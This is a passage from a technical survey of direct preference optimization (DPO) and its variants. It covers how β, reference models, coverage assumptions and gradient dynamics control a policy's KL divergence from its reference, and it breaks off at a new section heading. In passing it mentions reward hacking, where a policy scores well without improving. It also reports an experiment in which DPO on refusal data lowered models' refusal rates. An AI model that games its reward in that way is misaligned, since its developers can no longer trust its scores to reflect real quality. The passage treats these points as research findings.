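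| β | KL per token | Mean log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The peak of 1 nat per token amounts to about 100 nats over a 100-token response. The rows for β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 have almost the same mean gap, but the KL divergence is nearly three times as large at β = 0.001. So even the gap a run reaches doesn't determine how far the policy has moved.

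The reversal happened at very small values of β, and from 0.0025 upwards KL divergence fell as β rose. AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients automatically, masks much of the effect until β is very small. Kruzhilov's result is therefore compatible with the ordering that Tang and colleagues saw. It is mainly a reason not to assume that lowering β will always move the model further from its reference.

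The training loss does not reliably indicate a large departure either. DPO's loss depends on β times the gap, so halving β and doubling the gap leaves it unchanged. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six epochs, their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

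Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant. This keeps the minimum in the same place and removes the extra factor of β from the gradient, so the predicted gap falls steadily as β rises. With plain gradient descent, a suitable change of learning rate has the same effect, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new form trains better models. The new form makes β easier to tune but still doesn't set a KL target.

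### A different β for each pair

Using a single β for every preference pair treats a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as equally informative. *SP^2DPO* (2026) therefore assigns each pair its own β before training, based on an analysis of the responses' content. It says a larger β produces stronger updates and a smaller one ties the policy more tightly to the reference, the reverse of the usual reading. Both descriptions are partly true, because a larger β strengthens the first updates but also makes updates fade at a smaller gap.

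*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which instead adjusts β during training. For each pair, it estimates whether a slightly different β would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly. Training extra models to test this would take a lot of compute, so ε-DPO approximates them by combining the next-token scores of the policy and the reference. Moving the scores slightly further from the reference has roughly the effect of a lower β, and moving them back toward it has roughly the effect of a higher one.

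If the separation grows steadily as β falls, ε-DPO lowers that pair's β by dividing it by 1 + ε. If the separation grows steadily as β rises, it raises β by dividing it by 1 − ε. Otherwise it leaves β alone. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next batch. DPO already computes all the scores needed, so the adjustment requires no further passes through either model.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO, 35.6% for IPO, and 43.4% for β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for each batch. IPO scored lowest, so a loss with a finite stopping point doesn't guarantee better answers. However, Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier publications, and none of the scores is reported with a KL divergence.

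They also compared performance at different KL divergences, using Anthropic's dialogue data and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained each method at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 and used a small ranking model to judge the trained models' answers against the preferred responses in the dataset. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy. This comparison is better evidence than a benchmark score alone, but four settings per method show only roughly how well each performs at a given KL divergence.

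The reason for the gain is less certain. β-DPO raises β for pairs that already have a large implicit reward difference, to make the policy more cautious about them. ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with a small difference, which Lee and colleagues explain as a stronger training signal for confusing examples. Both rules improved on a fixed β even though they are nearly opposite, which suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from reweighting the gradients rather than finding the right KL penalty for each pair.

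### A reference that moves

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which keeps β fixed and updates the reference. The soft version blends a fraction of the policy's parameters into the reference after every step. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps.

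A hard update makes the reference identical to the policy, so every gap returns to zero and every pair's weight returns to 0.5. Training can then push the same responses apart again. If a pair's gap grows by 2 in each of five intervals between updates, its total gap from the original model is 10, although the gap in the loss never exceeds 2. β now limits movement within each interval, and the original model no longer appears in the loss.

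Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this extra movement. They argue that moving away from the supervised model is harmless if quality improves, and that fresh gradients can help training get out of a phase in which the probabilities of both responses keep falling. They measured KL divergence from the original supervised model using the open 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At equal KL divergence, policies with moving references scored higher than those with fixed references.

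In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO or ε-DPO did, and neither performed as well as ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. This doesn't strictly conflict with the TR-DPO team's result, because that team compared TR-DPO with DPO, while Lee and colleagues compared it mainly with ε-DPO. Each team did, however, find its own method the most efficient, using different models and judges. Both found that a moving reference lets the model move further from the original one, but it is still unclear whether the extra distance is used efficiently.

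### Methods with no reference

SimPO drops the reference altogether. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its reward for a response of |y| tokens as

(β/|y|) · log π(y|x).

The reward is β times the response's average log-probability per token. The loss is −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of rejected − γ), where γ is a target margin between the two rewards. β still controls how quickly the gradient fades as the two responses' average log-probabilities move apart, but it no longer corresponds to a KL penalty. For a single comparison, the loss again has no minimum at any finite reward gap.

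*SimPO* (2024) reports a "reasonably small" KL divergence from the starting model, even though the method's loss includes no reference model. Raising β reduced the divergence in both SimPO and DPO, more sharply in DPO at high values. Starting from the supervised model and stopping early evidently limit the divergence to some extent. But the paper measured it on preferred responses from held-out data, so the measurement could miss new kinds of response that the trained policy had begun to produce. *SimPO* also states that without explicit regularization the method could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without improving.

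Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. It trains the model to imitate the preferred responses and adds a term that raises their odds relative to the rejected ones. The imitation term pulls the policy toward the preferred responses in the data, and no separate fine-tuned model serves as a reference. *ORPO* (2024) reports that a reward model scored the method's outputs higher than those of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF at every model size tested, and that its best 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2. These results measure output quality, not how far the model moved from its starting point.

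### When the constraint is too tight

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that these methods hold the policy too close to its reference. IPO is the clearest case, because its target is to raise the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's by the same amount, 1/(2β), for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference's log-probability for the preferred response is lower than for the rejected one by more than this amount, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.1, the target increase is 5, so if the difference in log-probability is −8 under the reference, the IPO loss reaches zero when the difference is still −3.

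DPO would keep widening the gap between the responses in that pair, for the same reason that β has no effect when training runs forever. It can therefore eventually reverse any ranking in the reference, including a correct one if the label is wrong. Stopping at a fixed gap protects the reference's rankings equally, whether they are right or wrong. The better choice depends on how much the developer trusts the reference compared with the labels.

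In *SimPO*'s experiments, some settings scored better on AlpacaEval 2 despite a higher KL divergence, and the paper suggests that a strict constraint may not help when the reference is weak. Tang and colleagues likewise found that DPO at β = 100 kept the model too close to its starting point to reach its best performance.

The same training run can leave a pair badly ranked and also drift from the reference. Lowering β to correct the ranking weakens the only term in the loss that restrains the policy from departing from the reference. Raising β to limit the KL divergence may preserve the bad ranking and still let the policy drift toward responses that appear in no pair.

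## Responses that the preference data do not cover

A preference dataset contains a tiny share of the responses a language model could give. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the data compare only A with B, so the policy can give C at any frequency without changing the DPO loss. How far the policy can move from its reference this way depends on how rarely the reference gives C.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and C a probability of 0.01. Labelers compare only A with B, the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for both B and C, and β is 1. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 whenever A is 2.72 times as likely as B. The last column of the table is the RLHF objective, true reward minus KL divergence.

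| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DPO, C left alone | 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.010 | 0.582 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| DPO, C taken up | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.582 | 4.50 | −4.50 |
| RLHF with a wrong score for C | 0.405 | 0.149 | 0.446 | 0.582 | 1.44 | −1.03 |

Both DPO policies minimize the loss, although one stays close to the reference and the other produces C 99% of the time. The last row shows the RLHF policy for a reward model that scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 5. This error raises C's probability to 45% and makes the policy worse than the reference, but the KL penalty still keeps the policy from always producing C.

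That protection depends on the size of the error relative to β. If the reward model scored C at about 9.8, RLHF would lead to the policy that produces C 99% of the time. If the score were 5 and β were halved to 0.5, the KL divergence would be 4.43, almost as large as that policy's.

### Two kinds of coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this problem into a set of theorems about coverage. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference policy, and ask how much more often a trained policy could give a response than the reference does. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

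π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo.

An unrestricted policy could always give the reference's rarest response, so C_glo has to be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. In the example, C_glo is 100. For GPT-2, at least one of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses has a probability of 10^−470 or less, so C_glo would be at least 10^470.

Coverage within a KL ball is a weaker condition. It bounds the same ratio by C_K, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K. A method that keeps its policy inside the ball needs only this condition.

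C_K can still be enormous. If a response has a log-probability of −100 under the reference, a policy can give it about 10% of the time with a KL divergence of only 10 nats. The ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference is then above 10^42, about a tenth of what it would be if the policy always gave that response. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a KL limit allows exponentially large ratios, which is why they assume a reasonably small C_K instead of deriving one.

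### An accurate DPO policy with infinite divergence

Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee on the RLHF objective, even when its implicit reward is accurate on the reference's responses. Their proof assumes that the average squared reward error, over responses drawn from the reference, is at most a small number δ, whereas an earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues allowed arbitrarily large errors.

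Suppose the reference model produces only responses A and B, and never C. The optimal policy never produces C either, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. A policy whose implicit reward is too low by √δ for both A and B has an average squared error of exactly δ, so it meets the accuracy requirement.

Lowering the implicit reward by √δ multiplies the probabilities of A and B by exp(−√δ/β), and the remaining probability has to go to C. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, C gets 9.5%. The reference model gives C zero probability, so the log-ratio for C is infinite, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective minus infinity. Reducing δ to one in a million lowers C's share to 0.1%, but the divergence is still infinite.

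The DPO loss doesn't change, because the error is the same for A and B and cancels from the log-ratio gap. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. IPO's squared loss stops the gap from growing without limit but, like the DPO loss, doesn't constrain C's probability.

### The ceiling on RLHF's divergence

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's score r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′. They also assume that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for that reward model. From the formula for the optimal policy,

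KL(π‖π_ref) = (average of r̂ under π)/β − log Z.

Jensen's inequality puts log Z at or above the average of r̂ under the reference, divided by β. The KL divergence is therefore at most the difference between the two average scores, divided by β. Two averages between −R′ and R′ can differ by at most 2R′, which gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

In the example with the wrong score for C, the average score is 2.64 under the trained policy and 0.55 under the reference. The KL divergence can be at most the difference, 2.09 nats, and is actually 1.44. The general ceiling is much looser. With R′ = 5 and β = 1, it is 10 nats, although no policy in this example can have a divergence above 4.61. With β = 0.05, the ceiling would be 200 nats.

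The result also depends on the reward model's scores being limited. Song and colleagues concede that unlimited scores could lead RLHF to C as well, but they argue that this is unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, and DPO does not limit it in the same way.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) acknowledges that DPO can fail without global coverage, then proves performance guarantees for DPO by assuming that the implicit reward is bounded. If the implicit reward never exceeds B, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most B/β. The proof therefore assumes a limit on how far the policy departs from the reference and does not show that DPO enforces one.

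### What coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues also prove that enough coverage makes either method work. Write J for the RLHF objective under the true reward, and δ for the average squared reward error under the reference. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

- C_glo · √δ for DPO, under global coverage;
- C_K · √δ for RLHF, under coverage within a KL ball of radius K = 2R′/β.

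Both proofs use the fact that the trained policy is optimal for its own learned reward. The policy can therefore fall short of π* only if that reward is too high for its responses relative to those of π*. Training, however, controls the reward's errors on the reference's responses. If the reference gives the other responses often enough to limit the ratio to C, the average squared error for pairs of responses grows by a factor of at most C², and its square root by at most C.

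C_K is never larger than C_glo, so RLHF's guarantee is never worse. But for unrestricted language models, both constants can be so large that neither guarantee is much use in practice. The upper bound on KL divergence is more useful because it doesn't depend on coverage. If true rewards lie between −R and R, it limits RLHF's shortfall to 2R + 2R′.

A still weaker condition requires the reference to cover only the optimal policy. Raheja and Pochhi call this partial coverage, but the usual term in theoretical work is single-policy coverage. The worked example meets it easily, since the optimal policy never gives a response more than 1.5 times as often as the reference does. But the wrong score for C still ruins RLHF's result. Song and colleagues conjectured that ordinary RLHF has no useful guarantee under this condition.

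Later work mostly supports the conjecture. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) constructs a case in which simply optimizing the estimated reward fails under single-policy coverage, although the learner observes rewards rather than preferences. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning in a similar one-step setting. The two results are compatible because a learner can use pessimism, which lowers a response's estimated reward when the data contain little evidence about it.

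Standard RLHF doesn't use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), fast learning without pessimism has required either coverage of every policy or an amount of data that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. However, Song and colleagues describe a known pessimistic algorithm for preference data as computationally intractable. The χPO method instead penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does.

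### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use linear algebra to explain why preference training without a reward model does not control how far the model departs from its reference. They put the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for every possible prompt and response in a list. Each preference pair is a row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the list gives the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

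DPO, IPO and SLiC depend only on these gaps, so a change to the list that keeps every gap the same does not change the loss. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the null space. The Reddit summarization dataset TL;DR, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their main experiments, has about 92,000 pairs. It can impose at most that many constraints on a list with vastly more entries, so the null space is huge.

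One such change lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount and gives the freed probability to a response outside the dataset. In the smallest example from Rafailov and colleagues, A is preferred to B in one label, B is preferred to A in another, and C appears in no pair. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The solutions they list include (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the numbers are the probabilities of A, B and C. The second is strictly a limit, because the log-ratios of A and B are undefined when their probabilities are zero, but (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999) has exactly the minimum loss.

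A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same null space, so the data leave the same part undetermined in RLHF as in DPO. In RLHF, that part becomes a score, which developers can limit and which the KL penalty then counteracts, whereas in DPO it is already part of the policy.

The preference data can also omit good responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no explicit gradient that raises the probability of a high-reward response absent from the comparisons. If the data don't cover the best answers, a policy can therefore move far from its reference and still miss them.

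Rafailov and colleagues tested the argument on a small decision tree. A recurrent neural network picks one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model builds a response token by token, so it can produce 27 sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences. They then applied DPO, IPO and SLiC with a single preference between two of those three, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

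With all three methods, much of the probability moved to sequences outside the preference data, often to just a few of them. The trend was similar at every β, although one DPO run kept substantial probability on the preferred sequence. Repeated runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as one would expect from the null-space argument.

The experiment shows that gradient descent can reach such policies even when a network shares its parameters across responses. But one preference is extremely little data, and DPO has no finite stopping point when trained on a single label. Rafailov and colleagues also didn't train an RLHF policy on the tree, so the experiment can't show how much better RLHF would have done.

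### From the worst case to real models

The infinite divergence in Song and colleagues' proof requires a response to which the reference assigns zero probability. A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the KL divergence can't be infinite for responses of limited length. It can still be very large, as in the earlier example of a policy 100 nats from its reference.

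Song and colleagues have a second construction, in which no response has zero probability. As in the earlier example of odd responses, the implicit reward overrates an unlikely response. The reference gives this response a probability of 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward overrates it by n. With n = 100 and β = 1, the average squared error is only 0.0001, but the forward KL divergence exceeds 81 nats and the reverse KL is about 18 nats.

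*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) raises a more serious objection, that it is unclear whether DPO can output the policy in the counterexample. The worked example supports this doubt. If each response has its own adjustable score, a gradient step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference, training reaches the minimum loss at about (0.725, 0.267, 0.009), with a KL divergence of 0.11. The policy that gives C 99% of the time has the same loss, but plain gradient descent doesn't reach it.

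Song and colleagues report a simulation with 500 unrelated responses in which DPO raised the average probability of responses missing from the preference data. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, plain gradient descent on a separate score for each response should lower that average, so some other detail of the simulation may explain the increase.

In a real network, training on A and B also changes C, because all three share parameters, and this can help. Suppose the model represents B as halfway between A and C, and its implicit reward is linear in that representation. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, C's must be −1, and DPO lowers C's probability from 1% to 0.2%. Song and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which the data need to cover only the directions in which responses can differ. They use it to explain how DPO can find good responses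 outside its dataset while the probabilities of those in the dataset fall.

Shared parameters can also do harm when coverage is perfect. Gopalan and colleagues consider three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, which the reference model produces with equal probability. The policy has a single parameter θ, which multiplies the best response's weight by exp(−θ) and the middle response's by exp(θ), and leaves the worst response's weight unchanged.

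If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO increases θ to separate them. With β = 1, θ ends near 1, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ the other way. The same DPO loss would work if most comparisons were between the best and middle responses, so the result depends on which pairs labelers see.

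Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO. This doesn't refute the theorem by Song and colleagues, which assumes that DPO has already learned an accurate reward on the reference's responses. The policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example has only one parameter and can't represent the true rewards. But real networks can't represent every reward either, so the example shows how much the theorem depends on that assumption.

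AuxDPO adds adjustable terms to the DPO loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The larger gain supports the diagnosis of DPO that motivated AuxDPO, but accuracy doesn't measure how far the model moved from its reference.

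### A KL penalty on unlabelled samples

If the trouble is that DPO never samples from its policy, developers can add sampling without adding a reward model. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

DPO loss + λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

In theory, HyPO restricts DPO to policies within the KL ball, which gives it the same kind of guarantee as RLHF. But nobody knows the right radius, so the developer chooses λ by experiment. Yuan and colleagues also use the abbreviation HyPO for Hybrid-DPO, an unrelated method.

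At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. The current policy then generates new responses, which need no labels or scores. HyPO weights each response's log-probability by its log-ratio to the reference and treats that weight as a constant when differentiating. This gives the correct KL gradient on average and avoids the error of differentiating the log-ratio directly, which Shah and colleagues describe.

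Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' output. They compared HyPO with PPO figures from *REBEL* (2024), a paper that introduced another reinforcement learning method and used a similar set-up. The table includes the DPO baselines from both papers.

| Model size | Method | Results from | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
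| 1.4 billion | DPO | Song and colleagues | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | Song and colleagues | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 1.4 billion | DPO | *REBEL* | 42.7% | 29.6 |
| 1.4 billion | PPO | *REBEL* | 51.7% | 29.3 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | Song and colleagues | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | Song and colleagues | 50.50% | 48.98 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | *REBEL* | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | *REBEL* | 67.4% | 27.2 |

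HyPO reduced the KL divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The larger model's win rate rose by about 6 points, well beyond the variation between the three training runs. The smaller model's gain of about 4 points is less certain, because the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. Song and colleagues report only one value of β. A larger β would probably also have reduced DPO's divergence, so the results don't establish that HyPO wins more often than DPO at the same KL divergence.

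They also trained the larger model for five epochs, or passes through the data, to see what happens when DPO overfits. HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO did, which is direct evidence that the sampled penalty restrains the policy during long training. They report no win rates for these runs.

On general chat, HyPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. Song and colleagues had added a penalty on response length to HyPO for this test, so the KL penalty may not account for the whole gain. Sampling also lengthened the chat training run from 3 hours with DPO to 18 hours with HyPO, although HyPO still needs neither a reward model nor PPO's value network.

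More recent methods differ on whether they need fresh samples. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, which makes small random changes to the policy and checks which ones make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Its online version, like HyPO, uses unlabelled responses from the current policy to control the reverse KL. Chen and colleagues state that a KL limit does not imply coverage, which must be assumed separately.

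*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes DPO as implicitly applying a KL penalty of strength β. Its method, GANPO, adds a penalty on differences between the internal representations of the policy and the reference. This penalty is computed from responses in the preference dataset, so it can affect responses outside it only through shared parameters.

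HyPO still performs much worse than PPO. The DPO baselines differ so much between the two sets of experiments that each method is best compared with its own baseline. For the larger model, PPO beat DPO by about 14 points with less than half the KL divergence, while HyPO beat DPO by about 6 points. For the smaller model, PPO beat DPO by 9 points at almost the same divergence, so better control of the departure from the reference model can't explain that gap.

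Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. Three of them later pursued that idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which found most support for the explanation that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. Reinforcement learning can then focus on policies that are optimal for a relatively simple judge. If this explanation is right, adding a KL penalty to DPO can limit how far the policy departs from its reference without recovering everything RLHF gains from its reward model.

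## How response probabilities move during training

Many policies share the lowest DPO loss, and the training process determines which one a run approaches. The loss depends only on the log-ratio gap, so it can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this pattern.

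Suppose a model can answer a prompt with No, Never or Yes, and labelers prefer No to Never. The table compares two policies that widen the gap by 1, with β = 1.

| Policy | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Separate score for each answer | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.313 | 0.03 |
| Scores from a shared hidden vector | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 1.72 |

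In the second row, training raises the score for No by 0.5 and lowers the score for Never by 0.5, so No gains probability. A real language model instead condenses the text so far into a hidden vector and computes the score for each possible next token as the inner product of that vector with the token's output vector.

If the model represents Never as a stronger form of No, moving the hidden vector one unit in some direction might lower the score for Never by 3 and the score for No by 2, while raising the score for Yes by 2. The gap between No and Never still widens by 1, but Yes ends up with three-quarters of the probability. Both policies rank the pair correctly and have the same loss, but the second is more than 50 times as far from the reference in KL divergence.

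### When the preferred response loses probability

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives equations for how the two responses affect each other. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

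- ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l for the preferred response;
- g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² for the rejected response.

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the step is in the direction (−1, −1). In units of the step size, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 3, so the gap between them grows by 2.

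However similar the two gradients are, the preferred response can become less likely only if g_l is longer than g_w, because their inner product can't exceed the product of their lengths. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same condition and adds that how probability shifts also depends on how likely each response was beforehand.

A single update often changes response probabilities as intended. In a test with responses written by GPT-4o, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. The probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but those of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also rose. The paper suggests that this rise in similar responses could contribute to the fall in the probability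 of preferred responses over a full run.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. They showed that it can happen when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the model to give the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred answer's starting probability and its lowest level during training, averaged over ten prompts.

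| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, and Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, and Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, and Maybe, No and Never |

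When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" in lower case. When the two answers had similar meanings, some of it went to answers that meant the opposite. Even a harmless shift can move the policy far from the reference. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.03, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at least 4.3 nats, wherever the lost probability goes.

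The same thing happened with IPO, whose stopping point limits the gap between the two responses' probabilities but not how high or low either probability is. It also happened in models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to how training moves the hidden vector. Training pushes it in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. Other tokens whose output vectors point in that direction gain the most probability.

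For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients. To test it, Razin and colleagues ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

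The most worrying result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to every prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a small ranking model determined which was labelled better. DPO then reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

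When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Filtering helped as long as they kept no more than about 15% of the pairs. They don't claim that displacement is usually as harmful as it was before filtering. DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants, which suggests that displacement is often harmless when a prompt has many good answers. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is harmful.

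### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, called the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. A gradient step that makes one response less likely lowers its score and raises the score of every other response in proportion to how likely that other response already is, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

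The table shows one such step of size 1 for four possible responses. In the last row, a step of the same size also raises C, as DPO would if labelers preferred C to D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push down D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Push down D and raise C | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but A gains 0.10, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland prove that in this setting the rejected response always loses probability and the most likely of the other responses always gains. This effect is usually stronger when the distribution is concentrated and the rejected response is already unlikely.

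Researchers tracked a set of responses in a language model during DPO and found that all of them lost probability, including ones similar to the preferred response. They infer that the probability went to whatever the model already considered most likely, which might explain why some DPO models repeat phrases. Preferred responses also lost more probability when the model had first gone through longer supervised fine-tuning.

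Razin and colleagues object that the squeeze can't explain displacement in the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse. In the last row of the table, raising C and pushing down D have opposite effects on the other scores, so these effects cancel and C gains. With a fixed hidden vector, the preferred response never loses probability.

The objection is correct for that model, but the cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same hidden vector. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, so the push against a rejected token has no matching push toward a chosen token in the same context. Squeezing can therefore still happen at those positions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences.

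Their account predicts less squeezing when the policy writes its own training responses, because those responses are more likely under the policy. Displacement can still occur, as it did in the refusal experiment, where the models had written their own responses. But that dataset stayed fixed, so a rejected response could become very unlikely as training went on.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO. This raises the probability of the rejected responses before DPO begins to lower it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the method in more detail, reports that other responses then lose probability more slowly.

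The squeeze can also persist when a pair's loss is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes this to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already rates as poor. DPO gives these pairs less weight, but often not little enough to stop pushing the rejected response down. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens this push only once the rejected response has become very unlikely, and otherwise keeps it at full strength.

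### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

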